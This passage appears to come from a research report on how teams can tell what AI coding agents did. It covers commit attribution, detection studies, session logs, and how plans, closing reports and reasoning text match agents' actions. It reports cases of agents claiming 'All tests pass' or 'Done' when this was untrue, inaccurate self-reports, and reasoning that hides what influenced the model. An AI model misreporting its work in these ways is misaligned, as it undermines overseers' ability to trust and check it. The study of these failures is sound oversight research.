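The words "intention" and "gaze" may mislead when applied to software. Saying that Ben intends to make room for a headline describes his state of mind and gives Ana good grounds to expect certain actions. An agent's plan is text that may guide its later steps, but the agent may also depart from the plan without revising it. A teammate who reads the plan as an intention could therefore rely on it too much.

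Gaze has a similar problem. When a person looks at a paragraph for a minute, others reasonably assume they are thinking about it. When an agent reads a file, the text enters its context window, possibly shortened, and may not affect its next action. So Tom might be more reassured than he should be to learn that the agent looked at the refunds code.

One reply is that observers have always relied on indirect signs. Gutwin and Greenberg note that a person's pointer position is often a reasonable clue to where they are looking, but such clues can be wrong. With agents, observers lack experience of how reliable the signs are. All her life, Ana has watched people reach for things and then pick them up. Few people have comparable experience with an agent's plans, and what they have may not apply to the next model.

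Displays are clearer when they use plain descriptions instead of the borrowed words. Labels such as "planned steps" and "files read" describe what a system stores and leave the inference to the reader. Zhu and Cai suggest a further safeguard by defining "verifiable" to require evidence outside the model's own narrative. A plan on its own doesn't meet that standard, because it shows only what the agent wrote. When the plan appears beside a list of completed actions, Mira can compare the two and see at 19:00 whether step three is really under way.

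## Repository records: can a team tell which work an agent did?

In the example, Tom couldn't tell the agent's edits from Mira's because the records showed her account for both. Public code repositories give some idea of how common this problem is, because they store every change with a name and a date. They are also the largest body of observational data on three elements: presence (whether an agent is working there at all), identity (which agent it is) and authorship (which changes it made).

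### How an agent's work gets a name

Git, the version-control system behind most public repositories, stores work as commits. A commit is a set of edits saved together with a message. Four places in the record can name an agent:

- The author field names whoever wrote the change.
- The committer field names whoever added it to the repository. This may be a different person, for example when a maintainer applies a colleague's patch.
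- The message can end with trailers, lines in a fixed format such as "Co-authored-by" followed by a name and an email address.
- On a site such as GitHub, each pull request shows the account that opened it.

Git normally takes the author and committer from settings on the machine and doesn't check who or what chose the edits. Mira's agent ran with her settings and her credentials, so the author field, the committer field and the pull request all show "Mira". Only the trailer could identify the agent, and it appears only if the tool adds it and nobody removes it. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) contrasts this set-up with an autonomous one, in which the agent submits its work through its own bot account and can be identified by the account name.

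Merging can also remove an agent's name. Many teams use squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one new commit. If the agent's name was only in the original commits, it may not appear in the main branch's history.

### Four kinds of trace

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for agents in World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories. They searched three snapshots, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, for four kinds of trace. The examples in the table come from the first snapshot.

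| Trace | What they searched for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent's email address in the author field | OpenHands: 7,972 commits |
| Message signature | Phrases such as "Generated by Replit" | Replit: 385,668 commits |
| Name suffix | "(aider)" after a developer's own name | Aider: 355 developers, 25,215 commits |
| Configuration file | Files that set up an agent for the project | GitHub Copilot: 92,276 projects, but under 0.5% of commits |

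A configuration file is evidence of presence only. It shows that somebody prepared the project for an agent, but not which changes the agent made, if any. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had at least one commit with a Claude signature. In the rest, people may have used Claude without leaving a signature, or not used it at all.

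Commits with a trace of an agent peaked at more than 320,000 a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In the 315,426 projects with at least one such commit, the agents' share of commits, excluding commits by conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. These figures are minimums because nobody knows how many agent commits leave no trace.

The number of agent commits a team finds depends heavily on which trace it searches for. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits when they searched the October 2025 snapshot for the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When they also searched for signatures in commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, so the account search had found only 3.3% of them. A team that filters its own history by the agent's account could undercount the agent's commits in the same way.

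Counting pull requests gives different results from counting commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 of these but left only 843 recognisable commits, which they attribute to squash merges. Only 5,137 of the pull requests came from Claude Code. In the months that AIDev covers, commits revealed 7,102 repositories using Claude Code and pull requests revealed 1,915. They calculate that counting pull requests misses 79% of the repositories found through commits. The two totals alone would give 73%, so some of the 1,915 are presumably not among the 7,102.

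The kind of work agents do also appears to differ between pull requests and direct commits. Devin, which uses both, added features in 45% of its classified pull requests but in only 21% of its direct commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The samples come from different sets of repositories, but the gap is wide enough that a lead who reviews pull requests and never reads the commit history could get the wrong idea of the agent's job.

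Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand. Those based on bot accounts were always correct. Those based on message signatures were correct in 75% of the October sample and 90.5% of the April sample, and those based on name suffixes in 78.9% and 86.8%. Some of the errors involved people whose first name is Claude. Even when a match is correct, a co-author line doesn't show whether the agent wrote the whole change or one line of it. Khosravani and Mockus therefore advise reading message signatures as evidence that an agent touched the commit.

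### Can anyone recognise an agent without a marker?

Missing markers would matter less if a team could recognize an agent's commits from the work itself. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent or Human?* on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established public repositories. They identified the commits of five agents by account or, for Claude Code, by its co-author line. They then removed these signatures and other mentions of the tools, and trained programs to separate agent commits from human ones. They tested the programs only on repositories that were not used in training.

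The best program reached an AUC of 0.859, which means it would give a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one about 86% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. But agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits in the test, or 59 in every 1,000. At the threshold the researchers had set in advance, the program would flag about 88 of every 1,000 commits. Only about 29 of those 88 would be an agent's (a precision of 0.332), and the program would miss the other 30 agent commits. A large language model, gpt-6-sol, did about as well as the simpler programs on a smaller sample.

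Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, their main detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A version that used only the words in messages and code scored 0.524 on Claude Code when that agent was left out of its training data.

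The signal also changes over time. A detector trained in June 2025 recognised Copilot with an AUC of 0.83 the next month. Its AUC fell to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 by August without retraining. During the dip, fewer Copilot commits contained the tool's standard "Initial plan" line. Human messages have also grown longer, which narrows the contrast the detectors rely on.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that scores can help maintainers decide what to review first, but only disclosure identifies which commits an agent wrote. Their evidence supports this for the methods they tried. However, their "human" commits are, unavoidably, just those without a recognised signature, so some apparent false alarms may have been agents' work. They also tested commits whose signatures they had removed themselves, which may differ from the commits of people who hide their use of an agent.

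Ghaleb's results are more encouraging overall, though weak for one agent. Ghaleb tested AgenTag, a program that identifies the agent behind a pull request, on 33,580 pull requests by five agents. The program uses the title and description, the commit messages, the code, and measurements such as the number of files changed. Ghaleb reports a weighted F1 of 0.96 and a macro F1 of 0.84. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of an agent's pull requests that the program finds. The weighted average counts each agent in proportion to its pull requests, and Codex accounts for 65% of them. The macro average counts all five agents equally. For Claude Code, which had only 458 pull requests, F1 was 0.56.

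These tests used only pull requests written by agents, and the program had to identify which agent wrote each one. Telling agents from people is harder. Ghaleb reports an F1 of 0.89 for that task, on a sample with equal numbers of both, but few real repositories are split so evenly. Horikawa and colleagues' test shows how much this matters, because its weighted F1 was 0.919 even though its precision was only 0.332. Pull requests also contain more text than single commits, which probably makes Ghaleb's task easier.

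Both studies found stronger clues to authorship in the descriptions and commit messages than in the code. In Ghaleb's balanced sample, the descriptions and commit messages alone gave an F1 of 0.890, and the code alone gave 0.589. Adding the code to everything else brought no improvement, and three other ways of representing the code did no better. In older research on human programmers, by contrast, coding style is the main clue to authorship.

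The changed code is feedthrough and the description is intentional communication. Almost all the clues to the agent's identity are in the description, so a teammate who studies only the changed lines has little chance of telling that an agent wrote them. Anyone who rewrites the message removes most of the evidence, and an instruction to write plainly in a project's instruction file can do the same by accident. A simple rule such as "long message, therefore agent" doesn't work, because Codex, which Horikawa and colleagues left out, writes commit messages with a median of 35 characters. Ghaleb's program recognises Codex by this brevity.

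Agents also differ in how much identifying them depends on their markers. Ghaleb tried to identify agents from the text of pull requests, with and without trailers, links and tool names. Removing all of these lowered F1 by 0.009 for Codex and by 0.271 for Claude Code, from 0.717 to 0.446. Deleting a marker line therefore hides Claude Code's authorship more than any other agent's, and Claude Code usually works under a developer's account.

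An account with a person's name is also weak evidence that a person did the work. Of 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human, 334 (5%) mention an agent in their text.

### A trace in the record is not awareness

These studies used only records, so they don't show what the people who worked in the repositories knew. A co-author line is at the bottom of a commit message, so someone skimming a list of titles won't see it. To find out whether a teammate had seen it, a researcher would need something like Tam and Greenberg's readership history, which shows who has looked at an item.

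Evidence from public repositories could just as easily lead us to underestimate what small private teams know, because such teams talk more than strangers on the internet do. When a commit has no marker, the team may already know that an agent wrote it because Mira told them at lunch that the agent would fix the payment bug. But a colleague who joins next year and has only the commit history won't know this.

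In one of Horikawa and colleagues' cases, the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits carried no agent signature. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only to complete lines as they typed. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the record doesn't settle who was right. A marker might have prevented the argument if both sides had trusted it.

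### Automatic markers: Copilot and Visual Studio Code

Of these tools, the Copilot coding agent, which works in the background on GitHub's servers, has the most complete marking scheme. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who gave it the task as co-author. Each commit message also has an "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer with a permanent link to the session log.

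With this scheme, Tom would have known at 9:00 that an agent made the fix, that Mira had asked for it, and where to find out why it removed a check. The lines that GitHub describes include three of the four names that an agent's work can involve (session, account and task-giver), but not the model. Tom would still need access to the log and would have to search it. The link to the log is part of the commit message, so it can disappear if somebody rewrites the message during a merge.

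Claude Code usually reverses Copilot's order, listing the developer as author and "Claude" as co-author. A colleague who sorts the history by author will therefore see Copilot's commits grouped under Copilot, but Claude Code's listed under individual developers. Users can also replace Claude Code's attribution with any text, and Cursor's users and administrators can turn off its trailer.

Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, added markers of AI work that people hadn't asked for, and some of them were wrong. A setting controls whether the editor names Copilot as co-author never, only for code from chat or agent features, or for any AI-generated code, including automatic completions. Version 1.117, which Microsoft began releasing on 22 April 2026, changed the default from "never" to "any". A bug then credited Copilot with completions that had come from elsewhere, even for people who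 had switched off all AI features. Microsoft first narrowed the default to chat and agent features, then returned it to "never" in version 1.119.

The developer who had approved the change apologised. It's FOSS, a news site for open-source software, quotes him explaining that some customers expect the editor to mark AI-generated code. He also accepted that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI", as TechRadar reports in *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*.

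A false marker can mislead a team about authorship as much as a missing one. If the editor credits Copilot with work that Ana typed herself, Ben may ask her the wrong questions about it, or discount the next marker he sees. With the default back at "never", Ben once again can't conclude anything from a missing Copilot line, because most people leave a default alone.

### How much should a marker say?

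In July 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, argued in public about whether a team can tell which work an agent did. Their rule for recording an agent's help grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting and, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), arrived with Linux 7.0. Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, set out the format as an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name, the model version and any specialised analysis tools.

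The rule treats responsibility separately. A person who submits code to the kernel adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the legal right to contribute it. Agents may not add this line, so a human is accountable for every change, whatever the other line contains.

Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* objected on 1 July that the detailed tags had turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies. He could not see a use for the information. He preferred to stop asking for disclosure, since most people outside the core group ignored the request. As a compromise, he proposed "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to look carefully.

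Jonathan Corbet, who handles the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model (Corbet, 2026). Developers could find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, or if a model turned out to favour a certain kind of security flaw. He would not predict whether either use would ever matter. Brown (2026) remembered a third purpose, helping reviewers judge patches by the tool behind them, but he suspected that the differences they were seeing came from the operator's skill.

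Brown's doubt fits Zhu and Cai's view that results depend on more than the model. A reviewer can't tell from the model's name whether the person running it checked the result.

The next day Layton (2026), in *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, proposed abolishing the tag, arguing that the data were flawed and had no clear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, disagreed, saying that the tag already helped with many patches in his parts of the kernel and would help more in future (Kroah-Hartman, 2026). His reply is the nearest thing to evidence in these records that anyone reads and uses the markers, though it is one maintainer's word.

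Another suggestion was to record how much the model had done. The proposed comments ranged from saying that it had translated the commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner replied that each part of the kernel could set such rules for itself. Ryabitsev (2026) later replied with a shorter version that his agent could write, "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". The three words in brackets would probably help a reviewer more than a version number, because they indicate which parts of the work to check. However, the agent is reporting on its own work, and the line includes no proof that the report is accurate.

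Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated Brauner's compromise again on 22 July. He was reluctant to apply it without consensus and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. Several developers approved the change. By early September, the only information requested in a developer's copy of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* was "Assisted-by: LLM" and the analysis tools.

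The table compares what these markers tell a teammate who reads the commit and opens nothing else.

| Marker | Agent or tool | Model version | Session | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot coding agent | Named | Not given | Linked | Task-giver, as co-author |
| Claude Code's co-author line | Named | Not required | Not given | Developer, as author |
| Kernel, original format | Named | Given | Not given | Submitter, who signs off |
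| Kernel, short format | "LLM" only | Not given | Not given | Submitter, who signs off |

There is a strong case for some disclosure, because the detection studies offer no good substitute, but a weaker one for a detailed line in every commit. Corbet's two uses require the model's name to be stored somewhere, but people reading the history rarely need to see it. Those uses also work only for commits whose authors disclosed the tool, so a search after a copyright ruling would miss undisclosed uses of the tool. Disclosure is particularly relevant to the kernel project because it accepts patches from strangers and keeps them for decades.

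A team of four has different needs. Tom knows Mira and can ask her about the fix, so he mainly needs to know that an agent did the work and which session to open. A link like Copilot's tells him both, and the linked log can include the model's name for the rare times someone wants it.

Horikawa and colleagues suggest that projects enforce disclosure with an automatic check before merging. The check can confirm that a disclosure line exists, but not that it is true. A tool that writes the line from its own record of the session is a better source, if it can distinguish its own edits from the person's. The bug in Visual Studio Code was a failure to make this distinction. Horikawa and colleagues also want the attribution stored in signed metadata rather than in an optional trailer, so that it survives edits and squash merges.

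## Session logs: how well plans and reports tell what an agent did and why

Even if Tom had a link to the session log, like the one Copilot provides, he would probably read the agent's five-line message first and might stop there. If he did, his knowledge of action, action history and intention would depend on how well the message matched the log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how well agents' plans and reports matched their actions in several thousand real sessions. They compared the plan an agent states before it acts, the log of its tool calls, and its self-report (the closing message to the user). The agent writes the plan and the self-report, but the harness records the log, so both can be checked against it.

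### From developers' sessions to matched claims

The sessions come from a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. The developers had installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves the transcript of each agent session on a separate branch of the project's repository, links transcripts to commits and records which lines of each commit the agent wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a release with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls from 205 repositories. Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of the sessions. The developers had all chosen to publish their transcripts, so the collection over-represents early adopters and leaves out private company projects.

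Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, split the self-reports into 20,641 claims. Of these, 62.7% were about an action ("I edited the config file"), 32.0% were about an outcome ("all tests pass") and 5.3% were about something the agent did not do. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action in the log. For claims that included the name of a file or command, a simple rule picked the first log entry containing that name. When the rules couldn't place a claim, the language model looked for a match among the session's actions. The rules decided 45.2% of the claims and the model decided 52.8%.

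Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

Omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim ÷ all actions in the log)

Recoverability is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. The language model received only the report and listed the actions the report implied, using six types: reading, writing, executing, network requests, managing tasks or sub-agents, and other. The score is the F1 between the counts of each action type in this list and in the log.

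Plan-execution divergence compares the plan with the log, after turning both into sequences of the same six types:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is the number of steps in it, and L is the log. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both P and L in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned type of step in the planned order, and 1 if it contains none of them.

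### Five lines against sixty actions

Suppose the agent's message to Tom makes these five claims, and each one matches a different entry in the log.

| Claim | Kind | Matching entry |
|---|---|---|
| Customers no longer pay twice after a dropped connection | Outcome | A test run |
| Added a check to the retry code | Action | An edit to the payment file |
| Updated three other files to use the check | Action | One of the other edits |
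| Created a test payment | Action | A request to the test system |
| All tests pass | Outcome | The last test run |

Omission is 1 − 5/60, or 0.917. The third claim covers edits to three files but counts as one match. No message with five claims could score lower than 0.917 for this session, however well the agent chose its claims.

For recoverability, suppose a reader of the message lists one action per claim and gets every action's type right. Precision is then 5/5 and recall is 5/60, so F1 is 0.154.

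The agent's plan was to reproduce the double payment, find the retry code, add a check, run the tests and open the pull request. The types of these steps are, in order, execute, read, write, execute and network. If the agent skipped the first step, the divergence should be 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. But the score might still be 0, because installing the testing tool is also an "execute" action and could be counted as the missing step. So the measure can miss a departure from the plan when the log is long and contains many actions of each type.

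### What the reports leave out

In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Mean recoverability was 0.202.

When each claim counts for only one action, four claims for 59 actions can't bring omission below 0.932. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concede that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log, so what matters is how much shorter the report is and what it leaves out. They consider their omission figure cautious because the language model was lenient in matching claims to actions, and false matches lower omission. They do, but counting only one action per claim raises it. They also describe the recoverability score as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions, although an F1 score is not a share of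 actions. In the example, an F1 of 0.154 meant five actions out of 60, or 8%.

In the paper's own analysis, omission was about 1.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5) in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, although the abstract describes omission as unrelated to later correction. The difference is too small for Tom to judge from a thin report whether the work behind it needs more checking.

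Omission also gives every action the same weight, so leaving out 30 routine file reads raises the score far more than leaving out the one failed attempt that Tom ought to know about. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what matters by asking questions about the work. Agents in the study tackled 37 programming tasks in four stages: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record and wrote questions about them, 4,799 of which passed the validity checks. A fresh copy of the model then answered these questions from different parts of the record. Partly correct answers received half credit.

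| What the reader had | Mean length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| All reports and the running commentary | 7,533 | 54.5% |
| Everything the terminal showed | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without reasoning text | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

Like Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the study found that reports lose much of what the log contains, but it used its own agent runs instead of the SWE-chat sessions. The percentages measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. The same model did most of the extracting, questioning, answering and grading, which could favour the kinds of detail it picks out. Separate measurements with a DeepSeek model showed a similar gap between reports and the full record, 39.8 points compared with 40.7.

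Some of the missing information would have mattered to a reviewer. In one task, the agent discovered that its change could cause a server error for some sites. A user who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get an error page instead of being logged out. None of the agent's reports explained when this would happen. Two language models judged which of 200 sampled questions would be useful to a supervisor. On the questions both judged useful, readers scored 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record. No human supervisors checked these judgements.

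The losses also included information about rejected options, such as the approach that Mira's agent abandoned. An automatic classifier attributed 73% of this loss to reports that didn't convey the options.

Reports often mention the matter but give too little detail. Two human annotators put 55.4% and 59.2% of the lost information in this category, although the uncertainty ranges extend below half. In one case, the report mentioned a fake database program used for testing, but the agent had written two scripts with different jobs, and a reader couldn't tell what they were. Adding brief mentions to such reports made no measurable difference to the answers, while adding evidence from the log improved them. Some of that evidence contained wording close to the expected answer, which accounts for part of the improvement.

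The reports' short length is only part of the problem. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite reports at about the same total length, the readers' score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. The model had access to the full record, so this result shows what a report of that length could contain, but the agents might not achieve it unaided.

### Reports that are wrong

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure the accuracy of agents' reports by having a language model decide whether the session log supported each claim. When they checked 99 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with the model only 56% of the time, and it usually erred in the agent's favour. They therefore drew no conclusion from its estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. One claim they rejected by hand was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through test files but had not run any tests.

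For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared the claims in 435 SWE-chat reports with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. The 37.2% is not an estimate of the rate for the whole collection. They also couldn't resolve some claims from the records.

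Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done", although the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version.

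Most omissions are harmless, but a false "Done" can stop a teammate from checking further. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.6% of 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's work. Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became less frequent overall, but the share involving inaccurate self-reporting grew. Users had to send a median of three further messages to correct the problems they noticed. The count includes only errors that the developer noticed and mentioned in the session. Tom is even less likely to notice an error, since he wasn't there when Mira asked for the work and may not know exactly what she asked for.

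These findings support each other less than findings from three separate samples would, because their data overlap. More than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions come from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from Tang and colleagues' annotations.

An agent's reports are easier to check if the team has kept the session log. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that needs the log, because it compares each claim with the record of the work up to that point. It found 87.0% of the claims the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct.

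### How far a plan predicts the work

At 19:00, the plan is the most direct sign of intention that Mira has, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recovered a plan in just 2,646 of the 5,475 sessions with a log (48%). In the sessions with a plan, mean divergence was 0.357, and agents never carried out an average of 27.7% of the planned types of step. When the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand, 33 weren't in the agent's text. Such invented steps would make divergence look higher, while the coarse action types make it look lower.

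Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when divergence from the plan was high (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35), so departing from a plan was not a sign of bad work. An agent may read the code, learn that its first idea won't work and sensibly do something else. An alert for every departure would therefore probably produce many false alarms. But a teammate who schedules work around a step in the plan may wait for a step the agent never takes.

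In some sessions, the agent also writes two plans, a task list in a special tool and a description of its next steps in ordinary text. In the 535 sessions with both, the steps matched poorly, with a mean F1 of 0.275. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explain that agents usually write the task list early and base it on the user's request, while the text comes later and describes the next few steps in the code. The task list would probably be more useful to Tom, who wants to know which part of the shop the agent is changing. Mira, who is following the session live, could use both.

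The closing report may make departures from the plan harder to notice. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated how much of the sequence of actions in each report also occurred in the plan, and subtracted how much of it occurred in the log. A positive difference means that the report resembles the plan more closely than the log. The median was zero, but the difference tended to rise with the divergence between plan and log (Spearman correlation 0.548). Part of this correlation may come from the method, because both measures rise if the log lacks a type of action that the plan and the report both mention. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, but that doesn't rule this out.

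In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) studied 21,120 runs of programming agents and found that periodically reminding agents of their plan could reduce violations of it. The agents had received these plans as instructions, so the result may not hold for plans that agents write themselves.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intention

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act, and some products show this text. Tom might read it to find out why the agent removed a check, but how useful it is depends on whether it includes what actually influenced the model.

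Researchers often test this with a misleading hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option the model hadn't chosen. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its text acknowledges the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning text in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore learn of the hint's influence in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint.

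*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the source of the professor example, argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, though its experiments used fairly small models. If the argument is right, the 11.8% of cases without an acknowledgement may include some faithful accounts. That does little to help a reader who sees only the answer, because more is lost when the reasoning does name the hint and the reader can't see it.

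Answering quizzes that contain hints is very different from working on payment code for two hours. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested agents that act, using a poker simulator in which every decision had a correct move. Wang checked whether the agent's stated decision followed from its reasoning and, separately, whether the agent then did what it had stated. The move differed from the stated decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The reasoning was less reliable. In about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, the agent estimated the situation correctly and restated the right rule, but then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule.

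By this evidence, "I'll run the tests now" is a good forecast of an agent's next action, even if the accompanying explanation is weak. The divergence figures show that this reliability doesn't necessarily extend to a plan for the next two hours. The low inconsistency rates come from decisions that the agents had put in an explicit tag. When a program extracted the decision from free text, 22% to 26% of moves appeared inconsistent, largely because the program had misread the text. A display of an agent's next step would therefore be more reliable if it used a labelled field instead of the commentary.

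All of this assumes that people can see the reasoning. Only 670 (11.5%) of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and the median passage was 40 characters, the length of "Looking at the retry code for duplicates". They think the passages are summaries of longer reasoning. Mira can learn from a summary what the agent is working on, but it probably leaves out the alternatives the agent considered and the reason it chose one. She can't check the summary against the original to see what was left out. A product can also hide the text altogether.

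Losing the reasoning text does much less harm to knowledge of what an agent did. In Xu and colleagues' test, removing it from the full record lowered the readers' score only from 92.7% to 89.0%. The readers still had the tool calls and their results, and most of the questions were about facts, failures and progress. A team with a complete log but no reasoning can still find out what an agent did, but will more often have to guess why.

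### Plan, commentary and closing report compared

Dourish and Bellotti distinguish explicit information from information collected automatically. All three sources of intention are explicit in this sense, because the agent chooses the words. They differ in when the information arrives and in how easily a system can collect it without waiting for the agent to decide that somebody needs it.

| Source | When it is written | What it is good for | What it leaves uncertain |
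|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the work | The goal and the main steps | Whether the agent will follow it |
| Running commentary | During the work | The next step | Why the agent chose that step |
| Closing report | After the work | The purpose and the claimed result | What failed or was dropped, and whether the result is real |

The plan comes closest to automatically collected information, at least when it is a task list. The agent updates the list through tool calls as it works, so the log records each change. A system could pass the list to Tom at 18:05 even though the agent doesn't know he exists. The running commentary is also in the log, but scattered among the tool calls, and it added only 2.5 points to what Xu and colleagues' readers could recover from the reports. It mainly helps someone who is watching and can step in before the next action.

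The closing report is the weakest evidence of the agent's intentions of the three, although it is the one teammates usually get. The agent chooses what to include after the work is over, when it is too late for Tom to avoid a clash. The report is still the natural place to state the purpose of the change.

The plan and the report are most useful when shown next to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which planned steps have a matching action, and marking any claimed outcome that no logged action verified. "All tests pass" would then appear next to the test run, or next to a note that no test run was logged. Tom could check the claim without reading the other 59 entries.

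Tom could also ask the agent. In Xu and colleagues' study, agents scored 93.6% when they answered the same questions from a copy of their own session, slightly above a reader with the full record. If the team keeps the session and lets Tom use it, asking the agent would meet Dourish and Bellotti's objection that recipients can't get explicit information when they need it. But a model that already knew what had happened wrote the study's questions. Tom would have to think of asking about the refunds page, or start with a broader question, such as "What did you try that didn't work?" The study didn't test how well agents answer broad questions like that.

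## Case reports: when people did not know where an agent was or what it could reach

Mira's one advantage over Tom is that she can watch the agent while it runs. What she learns depends on what the program prints on her screen, and in early 2026 Anthropic changed what Claude Code prints.

### File names in Claude Code

Claude Code used to print the path of each file the agent read and each pattern it searched for. From version 2.1.20 it printed only totals, such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". Users could still open a more detailed transcript, so the agent's gaze was still recorded but no longer visible by default. On 27 January, Anthropic (2026) listed a new tense for these lines in its changelog ("Reading" during the work, "Read" afterwards), but it did not announce the removal of the paths and patterns in any entry from the second half of that month.

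The complaints reached the discussion site Hacker News on 11 February, where Boris, an engineer on the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny, answered them. The developers wanted the file names mainly so they could catch an agent starting in the wrong place. One of them, a chief technology officer who posts as btown, explained that files with "payment" in their names can belong to unrelated parts of a business, and reported seeing an agent go wrong this way at least once a day. btown wanted to see what the agent was reading in the first three seconds before moving on to another task, often another agent session. If Mira's agent had begun with the code for paying suppliers, she would have seen the mistake from the file names within a minute. With only "Read 3 files" to go on, she might not have found out until the agent started editing.

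Others used the file names to judge what the agent could see. One developer watched for the agent to start searching a large directory tree for something that had dropped out of its context window, and then interrupted it. Another often noticed from the list of files that the agent was missing context, and stepped in to supply it.

A user of a screen reader, software that reads on-screen text aloud, objected for a different reason. Sighted people can skim a long output, but this user has to listen to every line in order. The short lines with file names had been the only usable level of detail between no information and the full output.

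Boris wrote that Anthropic made the change because sessions had become much longer. When Anthropic released Claude Code, the agent could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. A year later it often ran for minutes, hours or days, with many more tool calls, and users told Anthropic that the output was overwhelming. Terminals also have little space and only one font size, and they sometimes render slowly. Anthropic therefore wanted to show the most relevant information by default and keep the rest easy to access. Its staff had used the new display for more than a month, and Boris wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

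This is a good argument for a shorter display, but a weaker one for replacing file names with a count. Several developers asked what use it was to know that an agent had read two files. Boris replied that Anthropic was looking for a balance and didn't want to hide everything, although it might hide more as models improved.

Anthropic first responded by changing an existing setting, verbose mode, to show file paths and search patterns without the agent's reasoning. Some users didn't realise the setting had changed, and one had scripts that relied on the old output for logging. Boris accepted that a new name would have been better. On 17 February Anthropic also changed the default view to show the current file or pattern beneath the summary line while the agent is reading. Anyone who isn't watching at that moment still has to open the details to see where the agent looked.

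### The hidden reasoning text

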